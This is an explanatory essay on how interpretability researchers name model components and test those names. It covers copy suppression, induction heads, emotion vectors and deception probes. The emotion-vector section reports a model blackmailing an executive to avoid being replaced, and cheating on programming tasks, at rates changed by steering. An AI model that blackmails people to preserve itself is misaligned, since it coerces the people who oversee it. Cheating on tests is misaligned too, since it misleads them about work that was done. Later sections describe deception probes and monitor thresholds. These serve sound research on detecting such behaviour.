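Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name into the answer and called them name movers. Replacing the output of two others made the model prefer the right name more strongly. These two also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to, so the researchers called them "negative name movers". The heads' weights supported this description. For 98% of the names in a sample, the name was among the five tokens whose scores such a head would lower most after attending to it, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, which reduces its penalty when it is wrong.

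This was better support than most names get. But all the sentences came from 15 templates about two people and an object, so they provided no evidence of what the heads do with words that aren't names.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They looked first at the 5% of predictions where removing the head did the most harm. In 80% of a sample of these, earlier parts of the model tended to predict a word already in the text, and the head attended to that word and lowered its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the model tends to predict "love" again. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In a passage about Adobe users' passwords, it lowers the score of a second "Adobe". The two-name sentences are another case, since the name movers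 predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence.

The weights fit this account for most of GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose predictions it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to that token more than to any other.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and calculated

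share explained = 1 − D₁/D₀

Here D₁ is how far the model's predictions move when only the head's copy suppression is left, and D₀ is how far they move when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average. The result was 76.9%. However, the stripped-down head kept the original's attention strengths, so the test didn't examine what determines how strongly the head acts on each occasion. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when or how much it acts.

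The new name also leads to a prediction that the old one doesn't. If the head suppresses whatever earlier components are about to copy, ablating the name movers should leave it with less to suppress. This happens, and the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair that follows.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had described the same kind of head on a different task. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it less likely. On repeated random tokens, the head that McDougall and colleagues studied does this more than any other head in GPT-2 small, so two teams had apparently named one operation after two different tasks. "Negative name mover" is still accurate for sentences about Mary and John, but tests on ordinary text showed that the head's operation is not specific to names.

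The guess about hedging has not been settled. Removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so someone could have called the head a "calibration head". McDougall and colleagues were reluctant to use that name because the effect on confidence might be incidental.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is repeated once. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the continuation from memorised text or from meaning. The name comes from inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so it will probably follow A again.

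*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) supports this part of the account. It tested eight small open models and found a head in each that scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the attention half of the test, where a random head would score about 0.01.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means getting better at a text or task by using what came earlier in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared in the same short period early in training when induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

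"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal only for small attention-only models. For large models, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt measured something different that people also call in-context learning. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task and checked whether it answered an eleventh correctly. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which supply the function vectors described by Todd and colleagues, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

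In the first ablation, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But induction heads are hard to separate from function-vector heads. Although few heads ranked in the top 2% for both, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% of the heads in its model. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation, sparing any induction head that was also a top function-vector head. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that weren't induction heads still seriously reduced accuracy.

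This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their measured effect on tasks with worked examples, but chose induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to choose them, which avoids the circularity of voxel-sniffing, but heads that help with some tasks with worked examples are likely to help with others.

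The results were reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the advantage of the 500th token over the 50th. Removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one term for two abilities. A long text repeats names and phrases, so a head that copies continuations helps predict its 500th token, but it helps less with completing "Egypt:" after the examples "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing".

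Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads start training as induction heads and then change, but never the reverse. They speculated that induction is a stepping stone. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea. They trained one model with a billion parameters as usual, and another that received no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens that copying from an earlier matching pair would have predicted correctly.

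| Accuracy | Usual training | No credit for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (early in training) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks that call for new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with no example sharing the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, repeated sequences as well as the ordinary one, so the loss of copying came from which tokens they left out. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can score points by copying one from the examples. The last row shows results without that help, and there the model that was bad at copying did better.

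Learning from examples evidently doesn't depend on the usual sudden growth of induction heads. But Şahin and colleagues' main results come from one training run of each kind, and their altered model still developed induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The experiment therefore can't show that function-vector heads would form without any induction heads.

Induction heads do still matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models that were learning to predict artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much worse, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating just the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in some models but had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family, perhaps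 because other heads can do the same job. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, so even copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. All three showed Yin and Steinhardt's pattern, but the other two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model.

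"Induction head" remains a good name because it describes the operation without specifying its purpose. In the two-name sentences, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output signals to later heads that a name has already appeared, which helps the model avoid that name. This finding would have been hard to explain if the heads had been called "in-context learning heads" or "repetition heads".

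### Knowledge neurons

In 2021, Damai Dai and colleagues gave the name "knowledge neurons" to neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks that seemed to express particular facts, such as a country's capital. They picked the neurons by estimating how much each contributed to the right answer. Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of that answer, and amplifying them raised it.

This is evidence that the neurons are causally relevant to the answer. But the word "knowledge" suggests that the fact is stored there, and if it is, those neurons should be a good place to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested a closely related expectation for layers rather than single neurons in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the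 model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back.

They then edited the facts at various layers, using several methods including ROME, and tested how well the tracing results predicted success. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained. Editing five layers at once, to match the number of activations that tracing restores, didn't make tracing a better predictor. One of the closest relationships they found was in a task that used the same noisy input as the tracing, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more.

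So a researcher who wants to edit a fact gains almost nothing from knowing where causal tracing locates it. That doesn't prove that facts are stored somewhere else. Tracing shows where restoring information at run time recovers the answer. As with Makelov and colleagues' edits, this need not be where changing the weights can alter the answer.

"Knowledge neuron" can now be taken to mean only something like "neuron whose activity affects the model's answer to questions about this fact". That description is too clumsy for a paper title, but it would be less likely to mislead someone deciding which weights to change.

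### Curve detectors

Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues considered most of the ways this name could be wrong. A neuron whose top images show curves might really respond to wheels, or to the colours and textures that curved objects tend to have. To test this, they drew artificial curves and varied their angle, radius and appearance separately. They regarded the neurons' responses to these drawings as the most compelling evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

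They also looked at images that activated the neurons only weakly, which the people who labeled feature 7012 never did. These images often showed straight edges or angles, as one would expect from a neuron that detects pieces of a curve. They concluded that any second function must be rare.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to read the algorithm from the network's weights and rebuild it as an artificial network, which they could not have done from any number of top examples. Their reconstruction comes close to meeting the replacement standard that Jonas and Kording discussed.

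*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and tested both neurons and features on artificial curves. It found curve detectors that the earlier work on single neurons had missed, which added to the list of curve detectors without changing what the name means. Cammarata and colleagues had said that the neurons together cover every angle, but the new features filled gaps in that coverage.

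Like "face-selective", the name was also easier to test than most, because anyone can draw a curve and change one property of it, whereas researchers have no equally simple way to make test inputs for desperation.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "blissful", the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. Then they removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations. This gave them one direction, or "emotion vector", for each word.

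As with a localizer, the vectors could have picked up something else about the stories, so the researchers tested them on other kinds of text. In one, a user says they feel great because they took Tylenol and their pain is gone, then asks for more. Raising the stated dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers, although the user's words were cheerful. This is hard to explain if the vector responds only to gloomy vocabulary.

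In a more demanding test, Claude chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. It tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and to avoid those that activated "hostile". The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. The more strongly a vector had correlated with preferences, the more steering with it changed them (r = 0.85). Vectors that merely accompanied the model's preferences wouldn't produce this result.

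The best-known experiment put the model in charge of a company's email. It learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They steered it by adding or subtracting vectors with 5% of the typical size of the activations:

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
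|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it.

General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have pushed the rates the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted a vector. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions doesn't explain the results either, since both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. But "urgency" or "running out of options" might fit the evidence as well as "desperate" does. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", and it becomes active when a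 programming test fails or the model is running out of room to finish a task. Researchers could test these names by comparing characters who are in a hurry but hopeful with characters who have plenty of time and no hope.

It is harder to tell whose desperation the "desperate" vector represents, because the same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and Claude itself. During one blackmail run, the vector's activity jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret. It would clearly have been a mistake to infer from this that Claude was desperate.

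Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a separate signal that stays with one speaker throughout a conversation. They trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotion from 15 options, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. Its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data, and they did not call it a "hidden emotion" direction.

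They were less cautious in naming the main result, which they called "functional emotions". They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and caused by the model's representations of emotion concepts. They say that this implies nothing about whether Claude feels anything, and that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in a brain.

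The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the phrase still claims too much. They argue that emotions have two main functions, helping a person interpret a situation and reorganising how the person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run, and these changes last until the danger is over. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's vectors do something like the first. They find no sign of the second, because the vectors affect what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context. They prefer to call the vectors semantic representations of emotion concepts.

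They also point out that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain. A review of hundreds of imaging studies found no brain region that was consistently and specifically active for one emotion, so a constant "fear vector" seems to them more like a learned concept than an emotion. This part of their case is weaker, because averaging 1,200 stories gives one vector for each emotion however much the individual stories differ. The vector's existence is therefore little evidence of how uniform the underlying activity is.

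Their argument about reorganisation is better, but it is also a testable prediction. They cite no measurement for their claim that Claude's attention doesn't narrow. A vector added in the middle layers can change what later attention heads attend to, so researchers could check whether steering towards "afraid" makes those heads concentrate on threats, and whether the effect outlasts the steering.

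*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a related objection to the steering experiments. A model that predicts text has to use the concept of fear to continue a story about a frightened person, so strengthening that concept will change what the model writes whether or not it has emotions of its own. Evidence of the model's own emotion would have to track what has happened to the system itself and go beyond the concepts it learned from human writing.

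Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They think the vectors belong to machinery for modelling characters, which the model acquired from its training text, but they reply that the Assistant is one of these characters and that whatever drives the character also drives what the system does. That is a good reason to study the vectors, but the distinction is still needed. "The concept of desperation, which makes blackmail more likely" describes all the experiments, while "Claude's desperation" adds a claim that none of them tested. "Functional emotion" can mean either, depending on whose definition of the function the reader uses.

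Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest monitoring models in use and looking more closely when "desperate" becomes very active. The more modest name is enough for this kind of monitoring, though some alerts will only reflect a user's situation, such as having just received an eviction notice.

### LeDoux and the "fear system"

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Joseph LeDoux, who did much to establish its role in responses to danger, used to describe it as the centre of a "fear system". According to the review *Understanding Emotions*, he later said he had been wrong to use the term.

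Much of the evidence came from animals. The amygdala helps to detect threats and set off defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. Researchers could observe all of this in a rat, but they couldn't observe whether the rat felt afraid. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* describes how the word "fear" came to be used for both the threat response and the feeling. Many of the scientists who studied these circuits used it to mean a state of the amygdala that involved no feeling, but they used it in its ordinary sense when they explained why their work mattered for people with anxiety. Journalists, the public and most scientists in other fields took them to mean conscious fear, and the amygdala became known as the place where people feel it.

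LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, proposes "defensive survival circuit" instead. He argues that people inherited from other animals a circuit that detects threats and starts a defence against them. In his view, fear comes from different, cognitive circuits in the cortex.

LeDoux changed his name for the amygdala, "fear system", because the experiments had measured defence, while the word "fear" also implied a feeling. The animal experiments still stand, and his old and new names predict the same behaviour in a rat. The copy-suppression head, by contrast, was renamed because it was tested on a wider range of inputs. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp concluded from much the same rat evidence that these deep circuits do produce the feeling, in rats and in humans, which would make "fear system" a good name.

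Both of them could accept "defensive survival circuit" as a description of what the experiments showed. The difference also matters outside the laboratory, because if LeDoux is right, a drug could stop a rat from freezing when it senses danger and still do little for a person who feels afraid.

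## What a name should have to pass

LeDoux decided that "fear system" was the wrong name only after the idea had spread well beyond his field. Interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to settle such questions earlier by working out what evidence a claim about a component needs.

### Proposed standards

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, offer the finest scale. They review research on how networks store more features than they have dimensions, and they sort claims about a feature into six levels:

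| Level | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value better with the activations than without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, reads the value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | They have recovered the feature's own direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
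| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that played no part in building it |

Reaching one level doesn't guarantee the others. A probe can read a feature's value even when nobody has recovered its direction, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

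The kind of decoder matters at level 2. A network can store two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) then recover both values unless both features are present. If each feature is present with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) for each, which is 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

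This scale is for people who have already decided to study features. Hu and colleagues treat that decision as a hypothesis. They want researchers to ask whether neurons, features, circuits or something else best explain a behaviour, whether the network uses the information, what operation each component performs, how the operations depend on one another, and what stays the same under other conditions. Every answer also depends on the method of measurement. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that separately trained sparse autoencoders can differ in their individual features but match in the subspaces, or groups of directions, that contain them. If the company trained a second autoencoder, it might find no counterpart to feature 7012, and the label might fit a group of directions better than a single direction.

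For names that describe an operation, the most important part of this proposal is the distinction between causal relevance and causal role. To establish the role, researchers need an intervention for which competing accounts of the component predict different results, such as Quirke's transfer test. Level 5 on Shi and colleagues' scale requires the effect to go through the claimed pathway, but several descriptions of a component could share a pathway. Hu and colleagues don't require a fixed order or a complete set of answers from every study.

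In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues recommend that researchers define the ability as well as study the component. They adapt the levels of explanation that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain: what the system computes, the algorithm it follows, the basic operations in that algorithm, and the parts that carry them out. Recalling a fact, for instance, means taking a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and returning the attribute that completes a true statement.

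Deception is harder to define this way. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who also build on Marr, ask what a formal definition of lying would be for an AI system, and when a model could meet it. They say that most interpretability research has focused on the parts and left questions like this one relatively unexplored. This is a particular problem for faculty names, because researchers can't show that a feature belongs to a model's deception mechanism until they have decided what counts as deception.

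Vilas and colleagues also recommend severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a wrong hypothesis would probably fail it. If a wrong name would pass almost as often as the right one, passing has a Bayes factor close to 1. Looking for a pattern in a component's top passages is not a severe test, since annotators found patterns just as often for random directions in BERT as for neurons. Researchers can check a method's severity by applying it to a system whose design they already know and seeing whether it rejects false explanations.

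*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* focuses on how claims are worded. It uses Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal question: what goes together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened on the same occasion if something had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't justify a claim about a kind later in the list. In a pilot study, a language model working under human oversight compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. It judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

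That figure depends heavily on how strongly one reads certain verbs. The study's codebook puts "encodes" in the strongest category, but the same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the weakest. When seven language models reclassified the claims using a single codebook, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The true share is therefore uncertain, but so much disagreement supports the complaint that these words have no settled meaning.

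The paper also argues that activation patching doesn't answer the third kind of question. This seems too strict for claims about activations. Researchers can run a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it would have written, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's life without the stroke. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have told the truth if it had not been deceiving, researchers first have to say which activations amount to deceiving, which is what the label was supposed to establish.

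In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on who checks the evidence. They describe two peer-reviewed papers, one by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and one by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Wilson Wu and colleagues later showed that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, with tools that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of those assumptions proved false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Such a warning could have helped people who planned to edit facts through "knowledge neurons". The platform depends on active users, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited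 them.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one name for a mechanism could meet demanding standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

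They first tried every possible circuit within the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for every way of naming its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Next they started from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A and not B" or "B and not A". They searched for places in the network where swapping activations between runs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicts (an interchange accuracy of 100%). They found 159 such places, with some for each algorithm.

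A smaller invented network shows how one neuron can have two names. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let

u = ReLU(A + B)
v = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1)
y = 3u − 2v

| A + B | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The output y computes XOR. If u counts as "on" at 1 or above and v only at 3, then u is an OR gate, v is an AND gate, and y is "u and not v". If instead u counts as on only at 2 and v at 1 or above, then u is the AND gate, v is the OR gate, and y is "v and not u". Both sets of names fit every activation the network can produce, so more examples won't help choose between them.

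Patching helps rule out wrong names. Suppose we run the network on A = 0, B = 1, but give u the value 2 from the run on A = B = 1. The output becomes 3·2 − 2·1 = 4, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. This is what we should see if u is the OR gate, since it was already on before the swap. If u were the AND gate, the swap would have turned it on and changed the output to 0, so the second set of names is wrong. But in the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, requiring a perfect score on swaps still left 159 possibilities.

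Their totals somewhat overstate the problem, because the same algorithm in two different places counts as two incompatible explanations. They count only 56 formulas for XOR, built from AND, OR and NOT, that a network of this depth could follow. Many of the 45,543 explanations therefore probably differ only in where the steps happen.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from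 ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

More recent work has found the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it appears to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. It found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with others.

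The names can still be useful despite these results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that small circuits with very little overlap could each account for the same task, but still considers them meaningful and causally relevant. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. In such a case, the name of the operation could be correct even without a uniquely correct list of components.

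Passing a test isn't enough to justify a name if a rival name would pass it too. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If two names for feature 7012 led to the same predictions in every use the company might make of it, the company could use either. "Deception" and "false statement" lead to different predictions, because someone can mislead a customer without saying anything false.

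### Four names for feature 7012

This kind of confusion also occurs in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that a general deception probe flagged many harmless fictional texts. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson whose task was to protect the company's reputation. This may be because the probe classifies honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A more specific probe for overt lies classified that answer correctly.

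The company can look for such mistakes by defining four possible names for its feature:

- Deception: the model is trying to give the person it is talking to a false belief.
- False statement: the model writes something that contradicts the facts in its prompt.
- Fiction or role play: the model is writing the words of an invented character.
- Talk about lying: the text mentions lies or liars.

The second definition counts a false line in a story as a false statement. This is a choice, because one could argue that fiction isn't false at all, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

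Every test prompt includes a service record showing that a car's brakes are worn. The researchers vary three other things. The model either answers a customer or writes a scene in which a salesman answers one. The reply says either that the brakes are worn or that they are fine. The customer mentions watching a quiz show, which is about either spotting liars or baking. Crossing these gives eight kinds of transcript, and each name predicts a different pattern of activity:

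| Setting | Reply | Quiz show | Deception | False statement | Fiction or role play | Talk about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | True | Baking | – | – | – | – |
| Customer | True | Liars | – | – | – | Active |
| Customer | False | Baking | Active | Active | – | – |
| Customer | False | Liars | Active | Active | – | Active |
| Story | True | Baking | – | – | Active | – |
| Story | True | Liars | – | – | Active | Active |
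| Story | False | Baking | – | Active | Active | – |
| Story | False | Liars | – | Active | Active | Active |

The model should write the replies itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that an earlier study put false statements in the user's turn, so it isn't clear whether the model would have made them. Researchers can run each prompt many times and sort the model's replies into true and false.

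The two kinds of transcript that have both a false reply and the baking show are enough to tell the four names apart. A feature that is active only when the reply goes to a customer fits "deception", one active only in the story fits "fiction or role play", and one active in both fits "false statement". If the feature is inactive in both, "talk about lying" is the only one of the four names left, but the feature could also be unrelated to all four. The other six kinds test for an unrelated feature and for one that responds to more than one thing. If the feature is inactive on all eight, "accusation" is worth testing again, because nobody in these transcripts accuses anyone.

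The names also predict different effects when the researchers intervene:

| Name | Feature ablated | Feature strengthened | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The model hides the worn brakes from customers less often | It hides them more often, sometimes with true but misleading remarks | False lines in stories change as much as lies to customers |
| False statement | It writes fewer false replies, both to customers and in stories | It writes more, even when nobody gains from them | Only replies to customers change |
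| Fiction or role play | Its stories lose their characters, but its replies to customers stay the same | Its replies to customers turn into scenes | Lies to customers change but stories don't |
| Talk about lying | It discusses lying less or less well, but lies as often | It brings up lying without being asked | Lies to customers change but talk about lying doesn't |

Each effect has to be larger than that of a matched control. If ablation has no effect, that doesn't refute a name that describes only what activates the feature.

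Suppose the feature is active on 90% of the false replies to customers, whichever quiz show they watched, and on 5% of everything else. Of the four names, only "deception" fits. However, a fifth, unlisted name, "false statement in the model's own voice", predicts the same pattern.

To separate the two, the researchers add two more kinds of transcript. In one, a customer who has read the service record asks for a false sentence about the brakes to use in a quiz, so the model writes a falsehood without deceiving anyone. In the other, the model truthfully tells a customer that the car passed its last inspection but leaves out that the brakes have worn down since. If the feature represents deception, it should be active in the second case and not the first. If it is instead active on 88% of the quiz sentences and 6% of the misleading remarks, the researchers can rule out "deception" as its name.

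Suppose also that ablating the feature reduces lies no more than ablating another one does, and that strengthening it produces no more false statements than the control. The company then has no evidence that 7012 helps to produce lies. But it can still use the feature to detect many of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses detecting known falsehoods instead of deception, and notes that this will miss more cases. In this example, it would miss salesmanship such as "passed its last inspection".

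### How much testing is enough

Researchers are not going to design a special test for every feature of a sparse autoencoder, and they need something to call a feature before they have tested it. Vilas and colleagues think an explanation with gaps, which they call a mechanistic sketch, can be useful as long as researchers are working towards a fuller one. Similarly, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses short labels made from top examples to help readers follow its tables, and says that they are not definitive names. The risk is that somebody will later mistake such a label for a result.

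Requiring fewer tests is easier to justify when the company only wants to predict something. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe to detect when AI agents falsify things, and it had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. The activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which was only processing a replay of what Gemini had done. The probe therefore can't have been detecting an intention to deceive in Gemini's own activations, but it still detected the behaviour, and an auditor might reasonably not care why.

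Even so, the high AUROC overstates how well the probe would do as an alarm. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even at these rates, most of the alarms could be false when falsification is rare. It therefore makes sense to measure a monitor at the threshold where it will run, which doesn't require a correct name.

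Neel Nanda and colleagues argue more broadly for pragmatism, saying that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* replies that success on a practice task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail later. It mentions probes that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. The company could respond by testing its monitor on more kinds of data, without asking what the feature represents. But it can't test every kind, and a well-tested name helps it choose which to test. Once the company knows that feature 7012 responds to falsehoods and not to misleading truths, it knows to test the monitor on misleading truths, where it will probably fail.

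Lan and colleagues also respond to people who think the field is too young for standards, or that standards would stifle new ideas. They say that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. If somebody says that a method simply works, they ask how that person defined success and whether the benchmark resembled real use. These are sensible answers, but minimal guidelines can easily turn into a checklist that people complete without thinking, which Lan and colleagues also want to avoid.

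The cost of a good test is often lower than it sounds. Suppose a feature should be active on 90% of some kind of transcript under one name and on 5% under another. If it is active on four out of five such transcripts, the Bayes factor is

(0.90/0.05)⁴ × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 11,000

in favour of the first name. This assumes that the five transcripts are independent, so five near-copies of one prompt won't do. But a few well-chosen inputs can be worth more than millions of random ones on which the two names agree. Most of the work goes into thinking of the rival and finding inputs that separate it from the name.

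How much of this work is worth doing depends on how the name will be used. Labels for browsing features require little more than each feature's top examples, but anyone who wants to turn a feature off to make a model more honest needs the interventions as well.

Researchers can also avoid claiming too much by recording the evidence along with the name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends treating a label as one part of a set of three, with the direction and the contrast that researchers used to label it. If all the honest examples are also formal, the same direction could just as well be called "formality". Its checklist asks authors what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out and where the claim applies. For the company's feature, the record might be:

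| Entry | Feature 7012 |
|---|---|
| Short label | False statement in the model's own voice |
| Active on | About 90% of such statements and 5% of the other transcripts tested |
| Names ruled out | Deception; false statement in any voice; fiction or role play; talk about lying |
| Not ruled out | Statement in the model's own voice that contradicts a document in the prompt, whether or not it is false |
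| Effect of ablation or strengthening | No more than the control |
| Tested on | Conversations and stories about a car with worn brakes |

The fourth entry is included because every false statement the model made in its own voice also contradicted the service record. If the model repeated a false record, it would make a false statement without contradicting any document, and nobody has checked whether 7012 would be active in that case.
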